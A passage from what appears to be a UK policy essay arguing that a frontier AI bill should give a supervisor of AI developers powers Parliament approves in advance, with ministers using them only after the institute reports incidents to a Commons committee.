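The condition for supervising whole companies looks much closer to being met. The summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta began in tests by the companies or their contractors, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 although the institute expected further jailbreaks. A law only on testing would therefore secure the part of the arrangement that has worked best. Ministers would do better to have the same bill include the duty on how developers organise themselves, even if they delay using that duty.

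Britain has a precedent for taking powers before using them. Narayan told MPs and peers in February that the government had sought "permissive powers" in the Crime and Policing Bill so that it could quickly bring more AI chatbots under online safety law. A frontier AI bill could work the same way. Parliament would approve the supervisor's powers now, and they would take effect when ministers asked for them and both Houses agreed. A legal response to an ignored finding might then take weeks instead of the year or more that a new bill could take.

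Ministers should not decide alone whether one of these events has happened, because they may be negotiating an investment with the company concerned. The institute could report each event to the relevant Commons committee within a week, and ministers would have 30 days to use the powers or explain publicly why they had not.
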